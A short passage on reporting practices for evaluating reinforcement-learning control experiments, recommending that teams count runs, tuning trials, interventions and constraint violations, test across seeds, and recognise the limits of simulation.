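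Teams could settle many of these doubts with little extra work by reporting how many runs they started, how many trials they used to choose the settings, and every time a person or a safety function intervened. Stenger and colleagues recommend counting constraint violations and showing how the machine moved as well as its final score, because a good score can hide bad behaviour. They also advise testing on several tasks with many random seeds, and provide 34 simulated variants of two standard control problems for such tests. Simulation can supply the thousands of runs needed to check a failure rate of one in a thousand, but it can't reproduce a fault that its designers didn't think of.
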